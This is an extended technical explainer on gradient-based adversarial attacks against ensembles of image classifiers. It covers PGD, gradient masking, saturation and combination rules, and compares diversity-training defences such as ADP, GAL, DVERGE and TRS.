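# Gradient-based attacks on ensembles with mismatched loss surfaces, and the limits of hiding gradients as a defence

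## What does a gradient-based attack need, and what is an ensemble meant to deny it?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph. The attacker changes its pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a classifier that had correctly labelled it a cat now labels it a dog. Researchers showed in 2004 that the simple classifiers in spam filters had this weakness. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, two groups independently found in 2013 that an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks was to write the attacker's aim as a function and follow its gradient.

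One proposed defence is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, its members, into a single answer. The idea is that if the members react differently to the same small change in the input, an attacker will struggle to fool them all at once. Attacks on such ensembles often fail, but researchers disagree about whether this is because few inputs fool the ensemble or because the gradient leads the search to the wrong place.

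### The attacker

A claim that a model resists attack means little unless it specifies which attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this specification a threat model in their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It describes the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. The goal is usually to get any wrong label, though a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

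The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest permitted distance between the original input and the altered one. This distance is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Under ℓ2, the attacker can instead concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

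A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues judge defences against white-box attackers, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defence may still draw fresh random numbers for each input and keep them private, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

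Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) question how realistic this attacker is in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, pointing out that an intruder with both the weights and access to the data stream might as well overwrite the prediction. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-norm perturbations match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails in this narrow setting will almost certainly fail in more realistic ones.

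### Climbing the loss surface

A classifier's loss, L(x, y), increases as the model assigns less probability to y, the correct class of input x. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts x to increase it. If every possible input is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground at that point, the terrain is the loss surface.

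The loss surface has one dimension for each pixel value, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so it can only be drawn in slices. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plot the loss at x + a·d₁ + b·d₂ for a range of values of a and b, where x is the image, d₁ points towards an adversarial example and d₂ is a random direction at right angles to d₁. Following the gradient uphill leads towards an adversarial example if the slice is smooth, but stops at the nearest local maximum if it is spiky.

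The standard way uphill is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. It repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(xᵗ, y) ) )

xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, and the starting image x⁰ is usually the original plus random noise within the budget. The gradient ∇ₓL(xᵗ, y) gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each rate, and α is the step size, so each pixel value moves by α in whichever direction increases the loss. The projection Π reduces any change larger than ε to that limit and keeps the pixel values in their valid range. The method is called "descent" by convention, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. A single step of size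 ε is the older fast gradient sign method.

This walk is not guaranteed to find the highest point within the budget, but Mądry and colleagues had empirical reason to trust it. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the peaks lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. However, they tested only single models, some ordinary and some adversarially trained (trained on adversarial examples generated against them, still among the defences that work). None of these models was designed to have gradients that are hard to follow, so the conjecture does not automatically extend to models designed that way.

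PGD needs a useful gradient, and operations such as rounding and counting don't provide one because their output stays flat and then jumps. The gradient must also be large enough not to round to zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But when a network is extremely confident, its softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, saturates. The computed loss and its gradient can then be exactly zero, in which case PGD doesn't change the image.

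The third requirement is subtler: the gradient must still point the right way one step later. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how badly this can fail. For a perturbation δ, the gradient at x predicts a loss of L(x) + δ·∇ₓL(x). Their measure is the worst error of that prediction anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x+δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

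It follows that the loss can never change by more than the gradient predicts plus this error:

| L(x+δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇ₓL(x) | + γ(ε, x)

The inequality separates two situations that look alike to an attacker whose PGD run has failed. If both terms on the right are small for every permitted δ, the loss cannot rise much and the model is hard to fool. If the gradient term is small but γ is large, the loss may rise steeply somewhere the gradient does not indicate. Qin and colleagues observed the second situation in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. When the training examples came from only one or two PGD steps, γ was on the order of 10. With four steps or more, it fell to around 0.1. Training against the weak attack had made the loss surface nonlinear enough to defeat that attack, but stronger attacks still succeeded.

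### Four ways to combine members

Suppose an ensemble has M members. Let zₘ(k) be the logit, or raw score, that member m gives class k for a given input, and let pₘ(k) = exp zₘ(k) / Σⱼ exp zₘ(j) be the corresponding softmax probability. Let cₘ be the class with member m's highest logit, and let 1{…} equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) set out the first three rules below in *MORA*, an attack on ensembles. The fourth picks one member at random, with probability qₘ for member m.

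| Combination rule | The ensemble's answer | What the attacker must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging logits | the class k with the largest (1/M) Σₘ zₘ(k) | lower the true class's average logit below another class's |
| Averaging probabilities | the class k with the largest (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k) | lower the true class's average probability below another class's |
| Voting | the class k with the largest Σₘ 1{cₘ = k} | give another class more votes than the true class |
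| Random member | cₘ, for the member m drawn | make Σₘ qₘ · 1{cₘ ≠ y} as large as possible |

None of these goals requires fooling every member, and the first does not even require fooling most of them. For example, with three members and one rival class, if the true class leads by 2 logits in two members and trails by 5 in the third, its average lead is −1/3, so the ensemble is wrong even though two members are right. Yu and colleagues found that this happens in practice.

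Averaging probabilities limits such an outlier's influence, since no member can contribute a lead beyond plus or minus 1, but a confident minority can still outweigh a less confident majority. It also requires a softmax in every member, and each softmax can saturate. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) treated saturation as a threat to its test results and reran its attacks on the members' margins, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit.

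Under voting, a wrong class can win without a majority if the other votes are split. With eight members, three votes for "dog" beat two for "cat" when the remaining three go to three different animals. If the ensemble instead picks one member at random to classify each image, the attacker aims to succeed often rather than every time. An image that fools three of four equally likely members works 75% of the time.

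### The defender's argument

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, put the case for mismatched members. To fool the ensemble, they reason, a perturbation must fool several members at once, so it must lie where the members' sets of adversarial perturbations overlap. Shrink the overlap and there are fewer directions left to attack. They gauge the overlap by comparing the members' loss gradients g₁ and g₂ at the same input, using cosine similarity:

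cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, so a change that raises one member's loss probably raises the other's. A value of 0 means they are at right angles. A value of −1 means they point in opposite directions, so a small step that raises one member's loss lowers the other's.

This argument applies to white-box attacks when PGD follows the gradient of a joint loss. The members' gradients then partly cancel, and the remaining gradient may be small or misleading, as Yu and colleagues describe. A step that raises one member's loss undoes progress against another. If the loss surfaces differ enough, no single direction raises all the losses for long, so the joint gradient is not a consistent guide for the attacker.

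The amount of overlap matters a great deal to an attacker who has no access to the weights and makes adversarial examples on a stand-in model, hoping they carry over. Kariyappa and Qureshi had this kind of attacker in mind. White-box attackers are better placed because they can compute every member's gradient separately.

Members' gradients can also differ widely and still share a direction that raises every member's loss. If two gradients have equal length and are at right angles, a small ℓ2 step along their sum raises both losses, each at about 71% of the rate that its own gradient would give. With two members, a shared uphill direction is ruled out only if the gradients are exactly opposite, and with more members, only if some weighted average of the gradients is exactly zero. Gradients at the original image are also an imperfect guide to where adversarial examples lie, since Mądry and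 colleagues found some in directions that ran against the gradient.

### Failing to find is not the same as nothing to find

Hiding gradients can stop an attacker's search for adversarial examples without removing them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by its resemblance to stored examples and so has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of such a classifier still fooled the original. Carlini and colleagues note that when masking makes gradient-based attacks fail, the set of adversarial perturbations has not necessarily shrunk.

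Zhang and colleagues give a working definition. A defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reserve the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from a defence's design, and they found it in seven of nine defences that they retested. They distinguish three types:

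- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients are too large or too small to use, often because the defence feeds a network's output back through it many times.

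An ensemble can show the first two through its combination rule alone, since counting votes is non-differentiable and drawing a member at random makes the gradient random. Conflicting members fit the list less neatly, because each member's own gradient may be correct and of ordinary size while their sum is a poor guide. Yu and colleagues still count this as obfuscation, which seems right insofar as there are adversarial examples that an attack can't find by following the sum.

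Robust accuracy, the field's main statistic, is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb them by up to ε. The true figure depends on the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each input, which nobody can normally compute, so researchers use the perturbations that an attack finds instead. Any successful perturbation is at least as large as the smallest one, and an input on which the attack finds nothing within ε counts as robust (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*). Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure for those test inputs, and a high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving for some inputs that no perturbation within ε changes the answer.

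The upper bound can be quite loose even for a respectable defence. Qin and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 and got 56.76% under a weak attack, 53.96% under a strong one and 48.79% under the strongest.

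## Why does the gradient of a combined loss mislead the attacker?

Disagreement between members can defeat an attack by moving the ensemble's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, further from the image, or merely by misdirecting the gradient. We can distinguish these effects exactly for linear classifiers, because the distance from an input to a linear boundary has a formula.

### Disagreement that moves the boundary

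Take a problem with two classes and M linear members. At the perturbed image x + δ, member m has the margin

hₘ(x + δ) = h + wₘ·δ

where h is the margin at the original image, equal for all members, and wₘ is the margin's gradient. Suppose that every gradient has an ℓ2 length of 1 and that every pair of gradients has cosine similarity c. A member is wrong once its margin drops below zero, so each member on its own is a distance h from its boundary.

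If the ensemble averages logits, its margin is the average of the members' margins, and its gradient is the mean gradient w̄ = (1/M) Σ wₘ. The squared length of the sum has M terms equal to 1 and M(M−1) cross terms equal to c, so

‖w̄‖₂ = √( (1 + (M−1)c) / M )

and the distance to the ensemble's boundary is

d = h / ‖w̄‖₂ = h · √( M / (1 + (M−1)c) )

Identical members (c = 1) do not increase the distance d. Members with gradients at right angles (c = 0) give d = h√M, which is 1.73h for three members and 2.83h for eight. Partial agreement limits the distance, because d approaches h/√c as M grows. At c = 0.5, d stays below 1.41h however many members the ensemble has.

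Under ℓ2, PGD steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the gradient here has the same direction everywhere. In exact arithmetic, PGD therefore moves straight towards the nearest point of the boundary, so if it fails at a budget of ε, every other attack with that budget must fail too. This means the extra distance is real robustness and not a result of gradient masking.

In *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues derive the same distance for an attacker who must fool every member. The two distances are equal because a step against w̄ lowers all the margins at the same rate, so they reach zero together. The distances differ when the gradients differ in length. If two members have perpendicular gradients, multiplying one member's logits by ten leaves its decisions unchanged but reduces the ensemble's distance from 1.41h to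 1.09h. An attacker can then concentrate on the member with the large gradient, which is why Dabouei and colleagues want members' gradients to be equal in length as well as opposed in direction.

The gradients can oppose each other only up to a limit, because the squared length of their sum cannot be negative. This means c cannot fall below −1/(M−1), which is −1 for two members, −0.5 for three and about −0.14 for eight. At the limit, the gradients sum to zero and d is infinite, but the ensemble's margin is h for every input. The ensemble is then a constant classifier, so no perturbation can change its prediction, but it misclassifies every image of the other class.

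Adam and Speciel (2020) give a similar warning in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*. They imagine an ensemble with one member per class, where each member always predicts its own class. This ensemble is useless, even though no perturbation fools all its members at once and it gets a perfect score on their measure of gradient diversity.

Their measure is the share of directions in which a small step lowers every member's confidence in the true class. For M perpendicular gradients, this share is 1/2ᴹ, or 1 in 256 for eight members. This makes the attack look harder than it is, because a white-box attacker doesn't choose directions at random. A small step opposite to w̄ always lowers every member's confidence, and with eight members it lowers each margin at 35% of the fastest possible rate.

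Adam and Speciel also expect independently trained networks to have roughly perpendicular gradients, in which case an ordinary ensemble would already get the √M gain. Evidence on transfer suggests otherwise. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. At ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, about 90% of the adversarial examples that PGD made on one copy fooled another. This transfer rate would be hard to explain if the copies' gradients stayed perpendicular throughout the range of allowed perturbations.

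### The same cosine under another norm

The cosine can be misleading under the ℓ∞ norm, which most benchmarks use. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) state in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that, in general, the distance to a linear boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, but the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values, because an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by ε at once and each change lowers the margin by ε times the size of that pixel's gradient.

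Two-pixel images are enough to show the difference. In both rows below the ensemble has two members and averages their logits.

| Members' gradients | Cosine | Each member's ℓ∞ distance | Mean gradient | Ensemble's ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | h | (½, ½) | h |
| (½, ½) and (½, −½) | 0 | h | (½, 0) | 2h |

Under an ℓ∞ constraint, the attacker can change every pixel at full strength, so an ensemble gains no protection from members that rely on different pixels. It does gain protection when the members' gradients have opposite signs at the same pixel, because any change to that pixel helps the attack against one member and hurts it against the other. A cosine similarity of 0 between two gradients doesn't show how much they conflict in this way, since their signs may be opposite at many pixels or at none.

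The distinction may matter less in a large image with dense gradients. If the gradient entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, two members conflict at about half the pixels, and averaging M members again multiplies the distance by about √M. The distinction matters more when members use separate parts of the image. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, built five such linear classifiers of handwritten digits by blanking out a random 75% of the pixels when training each one. Under ℓ2, the best attack aimed at a single member left the five with an average accuracy of 80%, as would be expected if it fooled only one of them. An ℓ∞ attacker would face much less of a trade-off, because changing one member's pixels doesn't reduce the budget for changing another's.

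### A loss that peaks in the wrong place

Now suppose the ensemble picks one of its two members at random for each image. The members have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have a margin of 0.9, and the ℓ2 budget is 1. The usual attack maximises the average of the members' cross-entropy losses. With two classes, a member with margin h has a loss of ln(1 + e⁻ʰ).

| Perturbation | Members' margins | Summed loss | Members it fools |
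|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.68 | none |
| (−0.71, −0.71) | 0.19 and 0.19 | 1.20 | none |
| (−1, 0) | −0.10 and 0.90 | 1.09 | one |

The loss is highest at (−0.71, −0.71), where both members still classify the image correctly. An evaluator who tested an ensemble on images like this one would record a robust accuracy of 100%. The true figure is 50%, because (−1, 0) fools one member. Fooling both would take a perturbation of length 1.27.

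More steps or restarts do not help, because PGD with small steps converges on (−0.71, −0.71) from any starting point. Even if it started at (−1, 0), where the attack succeeds, it would move away. An evaluator who checked only the final image would miss the success, though checking the predictions after every step might reveal it.

Every gradient in this example is correct. The attacker is misled because the loss rises as a margin falls from 0.90 to 0.19, even though the ensemble's accuracy doesn't change until a margin passes zero. Multiplying both members' logits by ten shows that the loss is at fault. This changes no decision at any input, but the summed loss becomes 0.27 at (−0.71, −0.71) and 1.31 at (−1, 0), and PGD finds the adversarial example from almost any start.

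If the same two members average their logits instead, the boundary really is 1.27 away, and the 100% is correct. The members, their gradients and the failed attack are the same in both cases, so the evaluator cannot judge from them whether the robustness is real, which depends on the combination rule. With three perpendicular members, the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error is 1.73h if they average logits and 1.41h if they vote, because a vote fails only when two members are wrong. If the ensemble picks a member at random, a change of h makes it wrong a third of the time. If the members average probabilities, the smallest change falls between the values for voting and averaging logits, and gets closer to the voting value as the members become more confident.

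Dbouk and Shanbhag show that when an ensemble's members are linear, each step against the averaged loss is identical to a PGD step against a single auxiliary classifier, whose gradient is a weighted mixture of the members' gradients. This classifier may not be in the ensemble, and they prove that the attack can therefore miss adversarial examples that exist.

Their proof uses two members with exactly opposite gradients. These cancel at the original image, so PGD never moves. The counterexample is valid but fragile, because almost any random start stops the gradients from cancelling and leads PGD to fool one of the members. A random start does not help PGD in this way against the pair with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1).

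The effect also appears in trained networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked a defence that chooses at random between two CIFAR-10 networks. They ran the attack first from one random start and then from ten, keeping the run with the highest average loss. The extra restarts could only raise that loss, but measured robust accuracy under ℓ2 rose slightly, from 69.28% to 70.14%, whereas restarts normally lower it.

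Perdomo and Singer's digit classifiers give a cleaner measure of how much an attacker loses by targeting the average, because attacks on linear models can be solved exactly. The optimal ℓ2 attack on the averaged classifier left the five members with a mean accuracy of 31.4%, while the best single perturbation left them with 12%. Neither result was limited by a poor search, so the whole gap comes from targeting the average. They found a similar gap on five ImageNet networks, 26.2% against 16.2%, but there the two attacks also used different search methods.

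### Gradients that vanish

Even a well-chosen loss stops helping the attacker once a member saturates. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient of a single member is −(1−p)wₘ, where p is the probability of the true class. At a margin of 20, 1−p is about 2×10⁻⁹. Most of these networks run in single precision (32-bit), where numbers just below 1 are about 6×10⁻⁸ apart. The value of p therefore rounds to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower the true class's logit becomes zero.

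The part of the gradient that would raise the rival's logit stays nonzero at larger margins, because 32-bit numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1. At a margin of 20, the attacker therefore gets only this part, scaled by 2×10⁻⁹. Past a margin of about 104, it also rounds to zero.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone sharply reduced the measured robust accuracy. Dividing a single model's logits by a positive constant doesn't change its decisions, so the original measurement had overstated the model's robustness.

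Scaling the logits down too far also produces a small gradient. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) scale the logits so that the gap between the top two equals a value t, chosen to minimise the relative rounding error. They take the worst-case rounding error in single precision to be 2⁻²³. With two classes, the useful part of the gradient is then proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28 and is nearly seven million times smaller at t = 20.

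This remedy is harder to apply to an ensemble that averages probabilities. Each member's contribution to the gradient is proportional to p(1−p), the slope of its probability. The slope is about 0.24 for a member with a margin of 0.5 and 2×10⁻⁹ for one with a margin of 20, so PGD follows almost only the gradients of the low-margin members. Once it has made those members confidently wrong, their slopes are near zero too, and PGD stalls if the high-margin members still outweigh them. Rescaling each member's logits would restore the slopes, but it would also change the members' influence on the average and therefore some of the ensemble's decisions. The attacker must therefore check every result against the original ensemble.

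Voting is the extreme case, because the gradient of a vote count is zero almost everywhere. In *MORA*, Yu and colleagues replace each vote with a softmax of the member's logits divided by 0.1, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow and stays close to a real vote. But dividing by 0.1 turns a margin of 2 into a margin of 20, so the softmax saturates and its gradient nearly vanishes again. Dividing by a larger number gives a more useful gradient but approximates voting less closely.

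### Members that count for too much

A sum of gradients can be large and still reflect only one member's loss. Suppose three members vote and their loss gradients at some pixel are +10, −1 and −1. The sum is +8, so PGD increases the pixel value, although decreasing it would raise the loss of two of the three members.

Ravikumar and colleagues call this gradient domination. They observed it in an ensemble of three CIFAR-10 networks. One network received ordinary images, and the other two received images reduced to one or two bits per colour value. The signs of the averaged gradient were almost identical to those of a single member's gradient. They then averaged the signs of the gradients, which gives −1/3 in the example above and decreases the pixel value. Across their tests, this multiplied the attack's success rate by up to 1.56 with no extra computation. The advantage was greatest at small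 budgets and had mostly disappeared by about ε = 0.03.

It was a fault for one member's gradient to dominate the combined gradient because their ensembles decided by vote. When an ensemble averages logits instead, a member with a gradient ten times as large does have ten times the influence on the answer, so the attacker is right to follow that gradient.

Summed cross-entropy also gives the most weight to members that are already wrong, because the factor 1−p grows as a member's margin falls. The factor is 0.007 at a margin of +5 and 0.993 at −5, so a member that is badly wrong contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient as an equally confident member that is still right. If the ensemble averages logits, lowering the wrong member's margin further can still help the attacker by lowering the average. If the ensemble votes or picks a member at random, lowering that margin further achieves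 nothing and may undo progress against the other members.

Perdomo and Singer avoid this with a reverse hinge loss. For a linear member it is max(h, 0), where h is the member's margin, and the attacker tries to lower it. Once the member is wrong its loss is zero and it drops out of the gradient. If some perturbation within the budget fools every member, they prove that PGD on the summed reverse hinge losses comes as close as desired to the minimum for linear members. When no such perturbation exists the proof doesn't apply, and that is the situation in the two-member example, where a budget of 1 is enough for either member but not for both. (Weighting members by how much each affects the ensemble's answer is another remedy.)

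Summing can mislead an attack on a single network, too. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits the usual margin loss into two terms, the highest wrong-class logit and the negative of the true-class logit. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, the input is 0, the attacker can move it by up to 2 in either direction, and the two terms have opposite slopes. The true-class term is steeper, so the attack goes to +2 and fails, although −2 would have succeeded. In the paper's tests, attacking the terms separately before combining them lowered robust accuracy by more than 2 points compared with the best single attack on six of 17 adversarially trained defences. The same arithmetic applies when the conflicting terms come from different members of an ensemble.

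### Gradients that go stale

Linear members have the same gradient everywhere, whereas a neural network's gradient changes as the input moves. After a small step δ, it is approximately

∇L(x + δ) ≈ ∇L(x) + Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the curvature of the loss surface. The old gradient remains a good guide as long as Hδ is small compared with ∇L(x). When members' gradients cancel, ∇L(x) shrinks, but Hδ need not.

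Eight members with unit gradients and a pairwise cosine of −0.14, close to the lowest possible for eight vectors, have a mean gradient of length 0.05. If curvature adds a sideways component of 0.05 over one step, it turns a single member's gradient by 3 degrees but the ensemble's mean gradient by 45. Curvature that hardly matters to an attack on one network can therefore defeat an attack on the average of eight. Curvature also allows a trained ensemble's gradients to cancel at every training image without the ensemble being a constant classifier, since the loss may rise steeply a short distance away.

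Smaller steps help because PGD recomputes the gradient after each one. Dbouk and Shanbhag also limit the step size in their attack, because it treats each network as linear around the current image. But a fixed step size is a compromise. Croce and Hein found that the loss under PGD levels off after a few iterations at nearly every step size they tried, and that continuing to 1,000 iterations made little difference. Their alternative starts with steps of 2ε and halves the step size when fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, returning to the best point so far after each halving.

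On ordinary defences, step size matters less than the choice of loss. Across 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy and 54.00% with adaptive steps. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss, still with fixed steps, lowered it to 50.42%. Few of these models had gradients that cancel, so the averages may understate how much step size matters for a mismatched ensemble.

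Curvature also affects the defender. If gradients change quickly, members that disagree at the original image may agree a short distance away, and the protection disappears. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes earlier work which found that robust ensembles need gradients that change slowly with the input and point in different directions, and that a training method aiming for both outperformed its predecessors. PGD is also more reliable on a smooth surface, so any robustness that remains against it is more likely to be real.

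### Which causes create robustness

A cause of misleading gradients creates real robustness only if it moves the ensemble's decision boundary. Opposed gradients move it when the ensemble averages logits, and smoothness helps preserve the effect across the perturbation budget. Voting can also move it, by requiring more members to be wrong. Five other causes make the boundary harder to find but do not move it: saturated probabilities, the zero gradient of a vote count, domination by one member, the weight given to members that are already wrong, and stale gradients.

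In *MORA*, Yu and colleagues attacked the same trained members under three combination rules, which allows a rough check. The ensemble below has three members trained by DVERGE, which trains each member on adversarial examples made against the others. The images are from CIFAR-10, and perturbations are limited to ε = 0.01 in ℓ∞.

| Combination rule | Robust accuracy under PGD | Under the strongest attack | Difference in points |
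|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging logits | 37.99% | 36.84% | 1.15 |
| Averaging probabilities | 44.49% | 25.26% | 19.23 |
| Voting | 31.48% | 22.91% | 8.57 |

Under the strongest attack, averaging logits is the best rule and voting is the worst, as the linear model predicts for perpendicular members. This order holds for all eight ensembles in these tests that kept at least 5% robust accuracy under every rule, but not among ensembles with almost no robustness left to compare. When PGD is the only attack used, averaging probabilities looks like the best rule instead.

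Averaging logits can still make an ensemble look more robust than it is. Yu and colleagues also tested eight members trained by Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, which directly penalises agreement between gradients. With averaged logits, robust accuracy was 53.67% under PGD and 30.66% under the strongest attack. PGD would have been exact for linear members, so the 23-point gap must come from something the linear model leaves out. Saturation is probably not the main cause, since an attack on the margin, which doesn't saturate, did no better than PGD, so curvature is more likely. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks, reached 30.89% without treating the members separately, which shows that a better search was enough to expose nearly all of the weakness PGD missed in this ensemble.

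## How are ensembles trained to disagree in their gradients, and what was claimed for them?

Networks trained separately on the same data tend to share adversarial examples, so an ordinary ensemble gives less protection than its size suggests. Between 2019 and 2021, four research groups proposed training the members together to share fewer of these examples. Their methods, ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, use different training objectives, and only GAL and TRS act directly on the angle between the members' gradients.

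### Four training objectives

ADP, short for adaptive diversity promoting, asks members to disagree about the wrong answers. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, take each member's probabilities, drop the true class and scale what remains to length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix V, training minimises

Σₘ CEₘ − α · H(p̄) − β · log det(VᵀV)

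where CEₘ is member m's cross-entropy and H(p̄) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the ensemble is unsure. The determinant is 1 when the vectors are perpendicular and 0 when two of them coincide. Shown a dog, one member might give 70% to "dog" and 10% each to "car", "frog" and "ship", while another spreads its spare 30% over "plane", "truck" and "cat". The hope is that a perturbation which pushes the first member towards "frog" won't push the second the same way.

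Pang and colleagues prove that, without the entropy term, the best solution is for every member to be certain of the true class, which leaves no probability on the other classes to disagree about. With their settings (α = 2, three members, ten classes), the ideal member gives the true class a probability of only about 59%. Most of the benefit seems to come from this lower confidence. Under PGD with ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the entropy term alone raised robust accuracy from 23.4% to 43.2%, and adding the determinant raised it to 48.4%. The entropy term also made the predictions more diverse, so the two effects are not fully separate. Neither term contains a gradient with respect to the image, so the loss does not directly control how predictions change when the image is perturbed.

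GAL, the gradient alignment loss of Kariyappa and Qureshi, does act on gradients. They want to lower the largest cosine similarity between any two members' loss gradients, and use a smooth substitute for that maximum:

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(gₐ, g_b) ), summed over all pairs of members a and b

Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy plus 0.5 × GAL. The networks use a "leaky" version of ReLU, the usual activation function, because standard ReLU outputs zero for every negative input and fills the gradient with zeros. The leaky version keeps a small slope for those inputs. Training also includes noisy copies of the images, so that the penalty applies around each image as well as at it.

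The substitute only loosely approximates the maximum. Three members with perpendicular gradients score 1.10. If two members have identical gradients and the third has the opposite gradient, the score is only slightly worse, at 1.24, even though the first two may share every weakness. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found something similar in a trained GAL ensemble of three, where more than 80% of adversarial examples transferred between two of the members. The loose penalty may not have caused this, but it does little to prevent it.

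DVERGE works from examples of what fools each member. Take a photograph of a ship, x_s, and one of a dog, x. PGD alters the ship until member j's activations in some hidden layer, fⱼ, come as close as possible to those that the dog produces:

zⱼ = the z that minimises ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², subject to ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε

A person still sees a ship in zⱼ, but member j tends to classify it as a dog. All the other members then train on zⱼ with the label "ship". The members take turns, and the hidden layer changes at random with each pass over the data.

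Unlike adversarial training, DVERGE doesn't teach a member to resist adversarial examples made against itself, only those made against the other members, so each member remains easy to fool alone. Yang and colleagues accept this because the fragile patterns that attackers exploit also help classify ordinary images. Their eight-member ensemble classified 91.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 79.4% for an eight-member ensemble with adversarial training.

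*TRS* (2021), for "transferability reduced smooth", returns to the cosine and adds a penalty on steep losses. For each pair of members, with gradients g₁ and g₂, the penalty is

λₐ · |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b · max over ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ r of ( ‖g₁(x̂)‖₂ + ‖g₂(x̂)‖₂ )

The absolute value makes perpendicular gradients the target, whereas GAL pushes gradients until they oppose each other. The paper avoids opposite gradients because members that have them contradict each other about the image. But when gradients are perpendicular, the attacker always has a single direction that works against every member, so they fail Adam and Speciel's stricter condition that no such direction exists.

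The second term uses PGD to find the steepest point near each image and flattens the losses there. This would make even a single network more robust, because a loss with a small gradient throughout the perturbation budget cannot rise far. A TRS ensemble's robust accuracy therefore cannot be attributed to disagreement alone.

### Which attacker each paper had in mind

The main claims on CIFAR-10 look similar until one compares the attacks. All budgets below are in ℓ∞.

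| Method | Attacker | Attack | ε | Reported robust accuracy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | white-box | PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 48.4% | 23.4%, ordinary ensemble |
| GAL | black-box transfer | strongest of five | 0.03 | 50.0% | 8.6%, ordinary ensemble |
| DVERGE | black-box transfer | 30 attempts per image | 0.03 | 65.0% | 0%, ordinary ensemble |
| TRS | white-box | PGD, 50 steps | 0.01 | 50.5% | 37.1%, DVERGE |

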